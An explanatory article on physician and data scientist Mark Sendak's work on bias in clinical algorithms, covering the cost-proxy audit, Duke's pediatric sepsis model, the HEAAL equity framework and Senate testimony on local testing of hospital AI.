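# Mark Sendak on algorithmic bias and health equity in clinical AI

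## What does Sendak mean by bias in a clinical algorithm?

Mark Sendak is a physician and data scientist who builds artificial intelligence (AI) tools for US hospitals and advises policymakers on how hospitals should adopt them. A clinical algorithm is any calculation or model, with or without AI, that informs a decision about a patient's care. It might rank patients by risk of kidney failure, or raise an alarm when vital signs suggest sepsis, the body's life-threatening overreaction to an infection. In the cases Sendak discusses, bias means that an algorithm serves one group of patients worse than another that is just as ill. He traces much of this bias to how hospitals treated patients before the algorithm existed.

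### Sendak's work and interests

Sendak's February 2024 *Written Testimony* to the US Senate Finance Committee outlines his career. He studied mathematics and health policy before completing his medical training, and became population health and data science lead at the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which develops new tools for Duke University's health system in North Carolina. By his account, the institute's team had developed and put into clinical use over 20 AI technologies since 2013, including Sepsis Watch, which monitors adults who come to the emergency department. The institute had also incubated four companies to sell AI products built at Duke.

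In 2018 a mentor asked Sendak how to get AI "out of the ivory tower". Hardly any hospital outside a few academic centers could do what Duke was doing. In 2021 he helped launch the Health AI Partnership, which by 2024 worked with twenty organizations to collect and spread good practice in adopting AI. The Partnership began as a curriculum project. Sendak told senators that its members interviewed close to 90 people and published guides to 31 tasks, but he soon realized that training helps only organizations whose staff have the time and background to take it. He co-led the Partnership when he testified, and he stressed that his views were not necessarily those of Duke or the Partnership's members.

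In 2025, after leaving Duke, Sendak founded Vega Health, which raised $4 million from Bessemer Venture Partners, according to Axios' *Durham startup wants to help health care systems navigate AI* (2025). Vega runs a marketplace of AI models that opened with about a dozen from Duke, including Sepsis Watch. It also helps hospitals monitor the AI they use, so it works for both buyers and sellers, a "middleman" role that Fierce Healthcare's *Vega Health launches out of stealth* describes. In June 2026 the company announced through Business Wire that it would also offer five models from PCCI, a Dallas developer that began inside a large public health system. Sendak is Vega's chief executive and still co-leads the Partnership, according to Hamad Medical Corporation's 2026 speaker biography, *Dr. Mark Sendak, MD, MPP*.

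So he now has a commercial stake in the subject. Requiring hospitals to test their algorithms locally, or giving them public money to do it, would enlarge the market for what Vega sells. He made his best-known remarks on bias in 2023 and 2024, before Vega existed, though his employer was already turning its tools into businesses.

### Labels, proxies and the 2019 study

The models Sendak's team builds learn from data on past patients, such as vital signs and blood tests. Developers give each patient a label, which is the outcome the model should predict, such as the time at which a child is recorded as having sepsis. Training adjusts the model until its predictions come close to these labels. For a new patient, the model then in effect estimates the label that similar patients received.

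Health records often do not contain what developers want to predict. Ziad Obermeyer, an emergency physician and Berkeley professor who testified alongside Sendak, gave the standard example in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024). No health dataset has a variable called "future health needs", so developers who wanted to find the neediest patients predicted future health care costs instead. Cost served as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. The choice looked reasonable because sick people do generate costs.

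Health systems buy software that scores patients by risk, and they offer high-scoring patients extra help managing conditions such as diabetes and heart failure. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one widely used commercial product of this kind in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had data on 49,618 primary care patients at an academic hospital, 6,079 of them Black and 43,539 White, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score, with more signs of uncontrolled disease. The team estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

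In an invented example, a patient with good access to care generates $2,000 of spending a year for each chronic condition, while a patient who faces barriers, such as a distant clinic or a doctor who orders fewer tests, generates $1,500. The hospital offers extra help to anyone whose predicted cost reaches $12,000.

| | Good access | Poor access |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 6 | 6 |
| Spending per condition | $2,000 | $1,500 |
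| Actual cost | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| Predicted cost | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| Extra help offered? | Yes | No |

The patient with poor access would need eight conditions to qualify. One patient with a $12,000 score can therefore have six conditions while another with the same score has eight, which is the pattern the 2019 audit found. The model predicts both patients' spending to the dollar, so a subgroup test (a comparison of a model's performance across groups of patients) would reveal the problem only if the testers checked the model against illness instead of cost.

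Obermeyer worked unpaid with the company's technical staff to rebuild the product using the same data to predict a different outcome, and the new version was much less biased. But according to the Senate Finance Committee's hearing record, *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), Obermeyer could not say in 2024 whether the company was selling the new version or the old one. Obermeyer believed cost-predicting algorithms were still in use, and said none of the companies involved had publicly disavowed them.

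Estimates of the number of patients affected are imprecise. Obermeyer put it at about 150 million a year as of 2019, while the industry estimates cited in *Augmentation or erosion?* give about 200 million for the whole class of tools. Senator Ron Wyden, the committee's chairman, proposed the figure of 100 million patients still facing discrimination in 2024 and then attributed it to Obermeyer, who had agreed only that the algorithms remained in use. The audit covered one algorithm at one academic center, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) notes that Obermeyer's team acknowledged this limit. Sendak and other experts who spoke to the health policy podcast Tradeoffs still consider it one of the few documented cases of AI harming patients.

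### Three routes to bias

Sendak had just read the audit when he began planning an algorithm to detect childhood sepsis in the fall of 2019. He told the podcast Tradeoffs that it made him hold his breath, because it showed how easily developers could hurt people by overlooking something. He drew a lesson that applied well beyond the use of cost data. The podcast's account of his thinking doesn't distinguish between three ways bias gets into a model, which call for different remedies.

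The cost algorithm's fault is a poor proxy. Even with ample records from every group, developers can go wrong if their label measures something other than need. The remedy is a better label, and later work suggests that it can help considerably. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, compared labels using AEq, a metric of how a model learns from each group's data. When total cost determined who counted as high-risk, AEq differed clearly between Black and White patients in that category (by 0.47, 95 percent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). When the researchers used active chronic conditions instead, the difference was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, but significant racial differences remained among lower-risk patients.

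Bias can also arise when the training data includes too few patients from some groups. People of color often make up a small part of this data, and a model can have good overall accuracy but still perform badly for patients of whom it has few examples. More data from those patients fixes this problem, but it doesn't fix a bad label. A cost-predicting model trained on a perfectly balanced population would still exclude the patient with poor access in the example above. This contradicts what Peter Shen of the medical technology company Siemens Healthineers told the senators, that training on a balanced mix of ages, genders and ethnicities yields unbiased algorithms. After six months of work with a disability rights group, Sendak told the hearing that there were almost no empirical studies of disability bias in the algorithms that hospitals currently use.

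The source of bias Sendak discusses most is unequal care that enters the data as if it were the standard. A model can learn the wrong thing even when the records are complete and the label names the right disease. If doctors are slower to test or diagnose one group, its members have later or fewer diagnoses in the data, and the model learns that delay as if it were a fact about their illness. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) calls this problem labeling bias, since a recorded diagnosis partly reflects a clinician's judgment and the resources at hand. Developers who train on such records take existing inequities and, in Sendak's words, "treat them as the aspiration for how health care should be delivered". His team came to fear that this would happen with the childhood sepsis algorithm.

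### The root cause and the technical repair

Sendak's central claim is that "the root cause of a lot of the bias is inequities in care," as he told Tradeoffs (2023). Some bias has other causes. For example, pulse oximeters, the clips that read blood oxygen through the skin, vary in accuracy between racial groups because of differences in skin. Their errors carry over into a model that uses the readings, even when every patient gets the same treatment.

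*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations known as STANDING Together, differs from Sendak on the root cause of bias in the cost algorithm, the best-known case. It identifies the cause as the use of past costs as a label, and adds that developers could mitigate the bias by reformulating the algorithm. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the patient with poor access in the worked example loses out only when the label is cost and spending per condition is unequal. Removing either factor would let both patients qualify. But changing a label is far quicker than equalizing access to care, and Obermeyer's rebuilt algorithm became much less biased while access stayed as unequal as before. If Sendak is read as saying that technical repair is futile, this result is evidence against that claim.

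He does not go that far, and his own team put great effort into technical checks. The stronger version of his point is that fixing a model by switching labels requires a better label, and sometimes there isn't one. Even chronic conditions enter the record only after somebody diagnoses them, so a person who rarely sees a doctor may still look healthier than they are under the improved label. Obermeyer told the senators that models should be trained on what happens to patients, not on what doctors decide. For instance, a model can predict sudden cardiac death from an electrocardiogram instead of predicting who currently gets a defibrillator. This works for an outcome like death, which is recorded however poor the care, but it is much harder for a disease that appears in the data only after a clinician orders the right test.

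An accurate prediction also doesn't guarantee equal care afterwards. An algorithm that passes every fairness check on historical data can still worsen inequity once a hospital uses it. *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)* explains that the Partnership's own assessment procedure allows for this possibility.

In the Tradeoffs interview, Sendak said he planned to bring anthropologists, sociologists, patients and community members onto his team to think through how bias might get into an algorithm, which a well-funded developer can do. He also argued that health care as a whole has to confront its own inequities. That work would take decades, and it gives a hospital little help in deciding whether to start using a particular tool this year.

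### Physicians' own bias

That decision also depends on how well doctors do without the tool, a point made at the same 2024 hearing by Katherine Baicker, a health economist and provost of the University of Chicago. Baicker told the senators that physicians have biases of their own, often without knowing it, because they judge each patient by the patients they happen to have seen, especially recent ones. Guidance from an algorithm can help correct this. Baicker's written statement cites research in which physicians focused on a few salient variables, while an algorithm could use many more, and a study in which differences in radiologists' skill led to both over- and underdiagnosis of pneumonia.

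This is a good reason not to measure an algorithm against perfect fairness, but it addresses only part of Sendak's concern. The biases in Baicker's examples mostly differ from one doctor to the next, so a model trained on the work of thousands of doctors will tend to average them out. Averaging does not remove a bias that most of those doctors share. If nearly all of them were slow to test the same group of patients, the model will learn the delay. Baicker acknowledged this, citing the 2019 audit as evidence that algorithms can perpetuate biases in past care. She argued that algorithms should supplement physicians and be tested in the settings where hospitals plan to use them.

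## What did his team find when it checked a childhood sepsis algorithm for bias?

The project began in the fall of 2019 in a Durham coffee house, where Sendak met Emily Sterrett, a pediatric emergency physician at Duke. Sterrett worried through every shift about missing sepsis. Early signs in a child can include a fever, a fast heart rate and a high white blood cell count, which a cold can also cause. Antibiotics treat sepsis effectively if doctors catch it quickly. As Tradeoffs reported, the two planned an algorithm that would check every child's record every 15 minutes and identify the children most likely to have sepsis.

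### Defining sepsis

The team first needed a way to label which children had sepsis. Because billing data is often incomplete, the developers spent a month with Sterrett building a definition from vital signs and laboratory tests. Sendak called this 50 to 100 times more complex than using billing data.

Later evidence supports the decision. *Evaluation of a Digital Phenotype for the Early Recognition of Pediatric Sepsis*, an undated Duke poster by Prizant, Saleh and colleagues, including Sendak and Sterrett, covers 28,399 hospital stays by children between November 2016 and April 2023. Billing-style diagnosis codes identified sepsis in 718 stays, while a strict definition based on clinical records identified it in 978. A national study covered in HealthDay's *EHR based definition of pediatric sepsis demonstrates strong validity* (2026) also found that a definition based on clinical records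 caught more cases than administrative codes, and that it correctly excluded a comparable share of children without sepsis.

A label built on laboratory tests still depends on what doctors did and when. The strict definition also requires four days of antibiotics, which a child gets only if a doctor suspects an infection.

After every change to the algorithm in the first 18 months, the team tested whether it found sepsis equally well in children of different races and ethnicities. In June 2022 the developers showed Sterrett a dashboard of every child in the hospital who had sepsis, but it didn't yet predict which children would develop sepsis.

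### Moorthy's finding

That fall Ganga Moorthy, a global health fellow in Duke's pediatric infectious diseases program, presented research on delays in care to the developers. Among children eventually diagnosed with sepsis, Hispanic children had waited longer than white children for someone to order blood tests, often by an hour or two. Moorthy suspected that physicians took illness in white children more seriously, or that waits for interpreters slowed care. She had hoped the algorithm could help find the source of the delays. Sendak realized that it might have learned them instead, and he recalled wondering how the team could have missed this.

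Moorthy does not appear to have published this analysis, so the number of children, the method and the margin of error are unknown. In a national study from the same period, *Racial Inequities in Sepsis Mortality Among Children in the United States*, Moorthy, Young and Smith (2023) analyzed data on 38,234 children with sepsis and found that Hispanic children were 9 percent more likely than White children to die in the hospital (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 14 percent). This difference is consistent with slower care but doesn't measure how quickly the children were treated.

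### How a model could learn the delay

In an invented example, Emma and Luis arrive at 6:00 pm, equally ill and both already septic. Emma's family speaks English and Luis's speaks Spanish. Luis's doctor orders blood tests 90 minutes later than Emma's does. Results take an hour, and the label puts the onset of sepsis at the time of the abnormal result. Developers train a model to raise an alert one hour before that recorded onset.

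| | Emma | Luis |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival, already septic | 6:00 | 6:00 |
| Blood test ordered | 6:30 | 8:00 |
| Recorded onset of sepsis | 7:30 | 9:00 |
| Alert, if the model learns the delay | 6:30 | 8:00 |
| Warning before recorded onset | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Wait from arrival to alert | 30 minutes | 120 minutes |

Emma and Luis have the same temperature and heart rate at 6:30, but Emma's record shows sepsis at 7:30 and Luis's shows it at 9:00. If the model trains on enough records with this pattern, it will give children like Luis a lower risk at 6:30 and alert later.

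It can do this only if something in the data distinguishes the two groups. That could be ethnicity, preferred language, a request for an interpreter, or just Luis's lack of blood results so far. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) studied a more extreme version of the problem, in which doctors never test some patients and developers count them as healthy. They proved that unequal testing creates no gap in how well a model ranks patients if the groups have the same clinical features and the same risk of disease for given features, but they thought those conditions unlikely in practice.

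A subgroup test could miss this problem entirely, though that is an inference from the example and not something Sendak has reported about Duke's tests. If testers measure how long before the recorded onset each alert comes, Emma and Luis both get an hour's warning and the model looks fair. The 90-minute difference shows up only if testers measure from an event that doesn't depend on the doctor, such as arrival, or if physicians reread the charts and judge when each child became septic.

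Statisticians have since worked on the same problem. In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) note that unequal diagnostic delay distorts both a model and the scores developers use to validate it. Their method estimates how often a group would be diagnosed if its diagnosis rate matched that of a reference group. In simulations, the underdiagnosed group had 34 percent more cases than an uncorrected model predicted, and the correction cut the excess to 2 percent. But developers can use this method only if they suspect that a group waits longer for a diagnosis, and Duke's team did not suspect this until Moorthy's presentation.

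### Two more months of tests

Sendak's team then spent two months on the problem, asking how each possible cause of delay would show up in the data and how to test its effect. They concluded that the algorithm was not slower to predict sepsis in Hispanic children. Sendak told Tradeoffs his best guess was that Duke had treated too few children with sepsis for the algorithm to learn the delay.

The guess is plausible, but it also weakens the conclusion, because a sample too small for a model to learn a delay from may also be too small for the team to detect one. The team has not published the size of the difference it measured or the uncertainty around it. In the poster by Prizant and colleagues, Hispanic children accounted for 13 percent of all stays. If they made up the same share of the 978 strict sepsis cases, they would have had about 130 cases in six and a half years, and some of those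 families would have spoken English.

Whether 130 cases are enough depends on how much alert times vary and how many cases the testers used. If the wait from arrival to alert has a standard deviation of five hours, a real gap of 90 minutes would reach statistical significance about nine times in ten with all 978 cases. But developers usually test a model on records they held back from training. With a fifth of the cases, 26 of them Hispanic, the same gap would reach significance only about three times in ten. The team may have used a broader definition that flagged 3,104 stays, 414 of them Hispanic, in which case the gap would reach significance about seven times in ten with a fifth of the data. These figures are illustrative, but they show that the strength of a "no difference found" result depends heavily on which cases the team tested.

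Another possible explanation for the result is that the algorithm relied mainly on vital signs. Staff usually take these soon after a child arrives, so the algorithm might alert on time even when blood tests came late. It matters which explanation is right because Sterrett hoped to share the tool with other hospitals. If relying on vital signs kept the delay from affecting alerts at Duke, it might do the same elsewhere. But if Duke merely had too few cases for the algorithm to learn the delay, the algorithm could learn it when a larger hospital retrained it on its own records.

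Childhood sepsis also appears to be rarer than the team would have thought. Tradeoffs reported about 75,000 US cases a year, while *New U.S. Estimates of Sepsis in Kids Point to Urgent Need* (Lurie Children's, 2026) puts the number at just over 18,000 hospitalizations, not counting newborns. Few hospitals will have enough cases to run this check well on their own.

### Did the algorithm go into use?

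In 2023 Tradeoffs reported that the algorithm was in final tests and due to go live that summer. The Duke poster suggests that it did not, at least in that form. The poster is probably from 2024 or later, because it proposes a comparison with the Phoenix criteria, a definition of childhood sepsis that *Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Emergency Medicine* dates to 2024. It still lists a silent trial (running the tool on current patients without showing clinicians its output) and use at the bedside as next steps.

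In the poster, Prizant and colleagues evaluate a set of rules for spotting sepsis in real time, which combines a checklist by Duke specialists with an adapted version of the strict definition. They describe the work as groundwork for future machine learning models. On past records, the rules caught 95 percent of the cases that met the strict definition, but only 30 percent of the stays they flagged met it. Hispanic children made up 13 percent of flagged stays, the same as their share of all stays, but this comparison doesn't measure delay, because a child flagged two hours late counts the same as one flagged on time.

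Duke does not appear to have published any results from bedside use. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports strong results, but they are for Sepsis Watch, the institute's separate and older tool.

### Are other algorithms harming Spanish-speaking families?

The result at Duke did little to reassure Sendak. He reasoned that because Hispanic patients often wait longer in emergency departments, some algorithms already in use must be diagnosing them late. He couldn't name one, but he told Tradeoffs, "I'm sure it's already causing harm to Spanish-speaking families."

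This is true only if these families get slower care, the delay enters the training data, a model learns it, and clinicians then act later than they otherwise would. According to the team, Duke's algorithm did not learn the delay.

The evidence on slower care is mixed. *Race, ethnicity, and language association with Undertriage in Pediatric emergency medicine* (Berkowitz, McCollum and Chamberlain, 2025) found that patients whose families preferred Spanish had 1.6 times the odds of undertriage, meaning that staff rated them as less urgent than they were. This is close to what Moorthy suspected. *Potential source of bias in AI models* (Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) covered 15,601 adults with sepsis in intensive care. It found no significant difference by English proficiency or Hispanic ethnicity in who had a lactate test, a key blood test in sepsis, on the first day. But staff watch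 all intensive care patients closely, and a test given 90 minutes late would still count as a first-day test.

OR Manager (2025) reported on a study of 3,640 adults with sepsis at two hospitals, in which those with limited English had 41 percent higher odds of dying in the hospital. Nothing in the report attributes this harm to an algorithm.

Results from newer models are somewhat reassuring. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* (2025) used records from several sites to estimate a child's chance of developing sepsis within 48 hours. According to ReachMD, the models performed largely consistently across demographic groups, but they did better for children on Medicaid than for those with commercial insurance. The 48-hour window also makes the label less sensitive to short delays, because a 90-minute delay moves few children across the cutoff. However,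 PECARN, a pediatric emergency research network, cautions that the models still need testing in practice, so they can't settle Sendak's claim about tools already in use.

The closest real case is at Arkansas Children's Hospital, which uses automated sepsis detection. The American Academy of Pediatrics reported that sepsis mortality there was 3.13 percent among Black children and 1.27 percent among white children, although the time from alert to treatment did not differ significantly. In MDedge's *Sepsis mortality greater in Black than White children despite similar interventions*, Dr. Chomilo pointed out that such alerts usually depend on staff entering vital signs and ordering tests, so a delay could occur before the alert. This is the same problem as in the worked example, but these findings don't show that the algorithm contributed to the deaths.

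The lack of a named case is only weak evidence against Sendak, because few people are looking for one. When the researcher Paige Nong interviewed officials at 13 academic medical centers, only four said they considered racial bias when developing or vetting algorithms. Bias is also hard to measure. In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) matched Black and White adults in two emergency departments and found that Black patients were less likely to get a blood culture, by 0.9 percentage points in one department and 0.7 in the other. They could not say how much this would distort a model, because nobody knows the true diagnoses of untested patients. Sendak had good reason to suspect harm but could not be sure of it.

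### Who should be on the team?

This episode convinced Sendak that he needed a broader team. His data scientists had tested the algorithm repeatedly without thinking about interpreters, and a Spanish-speaking parent who had waited for one might have raised the subject on the first day.

That doesn't prove he needs all the social scientists, patients and community members he had in mind. Sterrett, a frontline emergency physician, had worked on the project from the start, and the delay still went unnoticed for nearly three years. Another clinician found it by comparing waiting times between groups. The data scientists could have done that themselves if anyone had suggested it.

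Others have tried mixed groups on a small scale. Andre Holder's project on sepsis prediction brought together four clinicians, three data scientists, two ethicists and five advocates for three sessions in January 2023, partly to identify causes of unequal care that might carry over into a model. The following month, the Health AI Partnership held a workshop on equity. Duke's team had written up the childhood sepsis model as a sample case for it. *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations* (Sendak, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists a community representative among the six people who developed the resulting framework.

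After spotting a delay, a team still has to get children tested sooner, and Moorthy and Sterrett worked on that too. In *Causal Association of Physician-in-Triage with Improved Pediatric Sepsis Care* (2023), Moorthy, Pung and colleagues linked better sepsis care in one emergency department to having a senior physician evaluate children early, at triage.

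## How should a hospital judge whether an AI tool will widen inequities?

Few hospitals had a settled way to judge whether an AI tool would widen inequities when Sendak's group took up the question. For *Equity and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers* (2024), Paige Nong interviewed chief medical informatics officers and people in similar jobs at 13 academic medical centers and found that only four centers considered equity. Nong explained in Tradeoffs' *Lots of hospitals using AI few testing for bias* (2025) that at some centers a single person decided which tools to use. Thirteen interviews can't give a national rate, but other hospitals are unlikely to be doing better, since they tend to have fewer data scientists than academic centers.

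Sendak told the Senate Finance Committee in 2024 that the Health AI Partnership had asked ten organizations how they assess algorithms for equity and got different answers. *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)* reports that the Partnership had also interviewed 13 specialists in AI ethics and bias, who could not agree on the best approach either. So even hospitals with enough staff and interest had no standard method to adopt.

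### The 2023 workshop

On February 15, 2023, the Partnership brought together 77 people from ten health care organizations and several partners, including the American Medical Association. It asked them how a hospital considering a new AI tool should assess the tool's future effect on health inequities. Sendak and colleagues describe ground rules meant to get hospitals to talk openly about their own failings. The organizers did not invite regulators, journalists or software vendors, and participants agreed not to attribute remarks to any person or organization. Thirty people answered a survey afterwards and rated the workshop 4.63 out of 5 for feeling safe to share their experiences. The 47 who did not answer may have felt differently.

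Two teams presented algorithms they had built. NewYork-Presbyterian's algorithm predicts postpartum depression. PCCI, the Dallas developer whose models Sendak's company now offers, presented one that sorts patients into groups to help plan services. After each presentation, participants discussed the case in groups of up to eight, and then outside specialists responded. The specialists included a social scientist, an ethicist and an epidemiologist, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Health AI Partnership (HAIP) Inaugural Workshop*.

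Six people from different professions then turned the ideas into a procedure. They arranged their first draft by topic, and Duke data scientists tested it on the childhood sepsis algorithm. The testers repeated the same analyses under different headings. They asked for a single sequence of steps and for more precise instructions, such as whose approval to seek instead of whom to "engage". A project manager and two data scientists then tested a second version of the procedure on the same algorithm, and the manager found it demanding but manageable.

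The result was HEAAL (Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle). The paper has 18 authors, with Jee Young Kim of Duke first and Sendak last, so HEAAL is the Partnership's work and not his alone.

### What HEAAL asks a hospital to do

HEAAL covers five areas, which its developers call domains:

- **Accountability:** who oversees the tool and answers for any harm it does.
- **Fairness:** whether it works equally well for disadvantaged and advantaged patients.
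- **Fitness for purpose:** whether it solves the problem at hand, and whether a simpler rule would do.
- **Reliability and validity:** whether its output is consistent and measures what it should.
- **Transparency:** whether staff and patients know how it works and what its risks are.

The developers dropped a sixth domain, policy and regulation, because no single set of steps could fit every use of AI in every state.

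A hospital works through these domains at eight decision points, from choosing a problem to retiring the tool. The table uses the counts from the December 2023 preprint of *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)*.

| Decision point | Procedures, existing tool | Procedures, new tool | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify and prioritize a problem | 2 | 2 | First list of disadvantaged patient groups |
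| 2. Define scope and intended use | 13 | 5 | Check of local records for inequities; choice of tool |
| 3. Develop success measures | 2 | 2 | Equity objectives and fairness metrics |
| 4. Design the workflow | 5 | 5 | Plan for how staff will use the tool |
| 5. Generate evidence | 6 | 11 | Local tests and a pilot study |
| 6. Roll out | 3 | 3 | Staff training, communication and feedback |
| 7. Monitor | 3 | 3 | Trends in performance and inequities |
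| 8. Update or decommission | 3 | 3 | Decision to change, retire or extend the tool |
| Total | 37 | 34 | |

The numbers differ at the second and fifth points because a hospital adopting an existing tool must examine the data behind it before choosing it, while a hospital building its own runs those checks once it has a model to test.

A project manager and a clinical champion (the clinician who leads the project) take part throughout. Executives, department managers, frontline clinicians, data scientists, lawyers and patients join for certain steps. They draw on the hospital's past and current records, census data, the tool's training data, published research and interviews.

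In the preprint, patients have a role at every decision point except the third, where executives, managers and clinicians set the equity objectives. These can range from keeping inequity at its current level to reducing it significantly. Excluding patients from this decision is a weakness, because it gives them no formal say in how much inequity the hospital will accept.

### Following one tool through the steps

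Kim's team cites a published case of a tool that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. Clinics could use it to double-book those patients' slots so that fewer go unused. The walkthrough of HEAAL's steps below is based on that case, with invented details.

A clinic begins by reading research on missed appointments and asking patients why they miss them. Many have no car. The clinic's records confirm that these patients miss more visits, so staff list them as a disadvantaged group. The staff also consider alternatives to AI, such as reminder calls.

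Because a vendor built the tool, the clinic then checks its training data for faults. The data may include too few patients from some groups, or less accurate measurements for some groups. Good average results for a large group may hide poor results for part of it. The label may also be a bad choice. For example, if it counts late arrivals as missed visits, people who depend on buses will look less reliable than they are.

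At the third point the clinic sets an objective, such as narrowing the gap in completed visits between patients with and without cars. It then decides what staff will do with the predictions. Suppose staff book two patients into one slot because each has a 40 percent chance of not coming. A patient who does show up will find the other one there 60 percent of the time, and somebody will have to wait or have a rushed visit. Patients with a 5 percent risk get a slot to themselves. Double-booking could therefore give worse service to the people who have the most trouble getting there, even if the model is right about everyone. If staff used the same predictions to offer rides, those people would get more help.

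The clinic would next test the tool on its own records and run a small pilot, then train its schedulers and tell patients about the tool. Once the tool was in use, staff would track completed visits in both groups. If the gap widened, they would change how they use the tool or retire it.

In the published case, the reviewers concluded that double-booking would worsen inequities. Testing the model's accuracy by subgroup could have missed this, since the harm came from how the clinic responded to the predictions.

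### When a tool that looks unfair could help

The reverse can also happen. Kim's team gives the example of peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries, often in the legs. Doctors may underdiagnose it in disadvantaged groups. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients in each of two groups, and 60 in each have the disease. Doctors have diagnosed 50 of the 60 in the first group but only 30 of the 60 in the second. According to the records, the tool is correct for 50 percent of the patients it flags in the first group and 30 percent in the second, so it looks unfair. But if the hospital tested everyone flagged, it would find 10 missed cases in the first group and 30 in the second.

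A hospital can't tell from the records alone whether a low score reflects missed diagnoses or a bad model. Kim's team therefore recommends using such a tool and giving every high-risk patient a proper workup. This is a sound way to find out, but it means acting on a tool that has failed a fairness check, so a small pilot is a sensible first step.

Overdiagnosis creates a different problem. For example, staff may be too quick to record behavioral emergencies in patients from a disadvantaged group, and these emergencies can lead to physical restraints. A model that closely matches the staff's records has learned their bias. In this case, the hospital may aim to reduce such events in every group by offering support to the patients the model flags.

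### Local testing

In written answers to the Senate Finance Committee, Sendak recommended that hospitals test every AI tool in three stages. They would first run it on their own historical data, then test it in a silent trial, and then monitor it continuously once clinicians were using it. He wanted developers to tell hospitals how well a tool should perform before moving to the next stage, and he wanted hospitals to publish some of the results from each stage.

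These stages catch different problems. A test on historical data is quick and allows comparisons between groups, but its results reflect any delays or gaps in past diagnoses. A silent trial can reveal, for instance, that blood results reach the model too late to be useful, but it can't show how clinicians would respond, because they don't see the output. Only monitoring can show whether patients are better off, and its results are hard to interpret, because when a tool's warning helps doctors prevent a complication, the warning will look like a false alarm.

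In a *JAMA Network Open* commentary, *Proactive Algorithm Monitoring to Ensure Health Equity*, Sendak, Balu and Hernandez (2023) called for hospitals to monitor algorithms for problems before anyone reports them. They appear to have been responding to *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* (2023), which the journal published in the same issue with an invited commentary. The principles include promoting equity in every phase of an algorithm's life, being explicit about trade-offs in fairness, and making someone accountable for the results. A hospital can hardly hold anyone accountable for results it doesn't track, so accountability requires monitoring.

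Senator Bill Cassidy, a gastroenterologist, doubted that most hospitals could do any of this. When Sendak told the hearing that every health care organization needs to be able to govern AI locally, Cassidy replied, "That seems impossible." He added that a small rural hospital wasn't going to do it.

Sendak's answer is a network in which experienced "hub" hospitals give technical help to "spokes" that are new to AI. He argued that central testing could not keep up with thousands of hospitals and a fast-growing number of products, and that it would miss local differences in patients, computer systems and ways of working.

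This meets only part of Cassidy's objection, because a small hospital that borrows a data scientist from a hub still has few patients. Even Duke may have had too few cases of childhood sepsis to detect a delay in one ethnic group, and a rural hospital would have far fewer. Comparing groups therefore requires data pooled from many hospitals, while each hospital checks that the tool works with its own records and staff. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law who testified alongside Sendak, proposed a similar division of labor, in which shared "assurance labs" would do some of the evaluation for organizations without the resources and hospitals would handle workflow problems. Sendak also accepted that outside testing is necessary but not sufficient.

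### Disability and the Rhode Island proposal

Pooled data matters most for groups that hospitals rarely study. HEAAL's definition of health equity includes disability. But given the shortage of studies that Sendak described to the senators, a hospital that puts disabled patients on its list at the first decision point would find little published research to guide it.

The problem extends beyond disability. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity*, a 2026 evidence synthesis, cites a review that found only five of 84 studies of surgical decision-support tools reported any equity analysis.

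Senator Sheldon Whitehouse asked about Rhode Island's all-payer claims database, which gathers health insurance claims from across the state. Sendak proposed using it to test AI products on different groups of patients, including groups defined by disability and socioeconomic status. Researchers could also compare the biases that affect people on Medicare with those that affect people on Medicaid. He offered his Duke team's help with equity assessments.

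The proposal would suit some tools much better than others. Claims show what insurers paid for, so researchers could use them to check a model that predicts costs or hospital admissions. Researchers could also use claims to identify many disabled people, since most people under 65 on Medicare qualify because of a disability. But claims generally lack the vital signs and detailed test results that a sepsis model needs. They also omit care that patients needed but never received, and people without insurance leave no claims.

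### Oversight at Duke

Duke's health system has a standing process, called Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Oversight, for vetting every clinical algorithm it uses or plans to use, whether or not the algorithm involves AI. According to Duke University's *Duke AI Health*, reviewers check that each one is safe and effective, easy to use, fair and equitable, and compliant with regulations. They continue to monitor algorithms in use, in case the patient population changes.

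Sendak deserves only part of the credit for this process. Nicoleta Economou directs it, and Michael Cary, a nursing professor, is responsible for developing criteria for reducing bias. Sendak told the senators that his institute was one of three Duke groups helping to lead it. Economou reports "fairness and equity benefits" from the oversight, but Duke's account gives no figures for them.

Stanford's process emphasizes interviews more. Mello told the hearing that Stanford data scientists evaluate each proposed tool for bias and usefulness, while ethicists ask patients, clinicians and developers about their concerns. These interviews might reveal problems such as waits for interpreters.

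### Does using HEAAL change anything?

The tests at Duke showed that trained staff could complete HEAAL. The project manager said it was particularly helpful for understanding potential gaps in algorithms, but *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)* does not list any gaps in the sepsis algorithm or any changes Duke made as a result. The testers also worked at the same institute as Kim and Sendak.

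All the algorithms in the Duke trial were built in-house, but hospitals get the overwhelming majority of their AI from outside developers. For those tools, the longest stage is the second decision point, where several of the 13 procedures require access to the developer's training data, which a vendor may refuse to share. The trial could not show how a hospital would handle such a refusal. Kim's team also had not yet validated HEAAL for generative AI.

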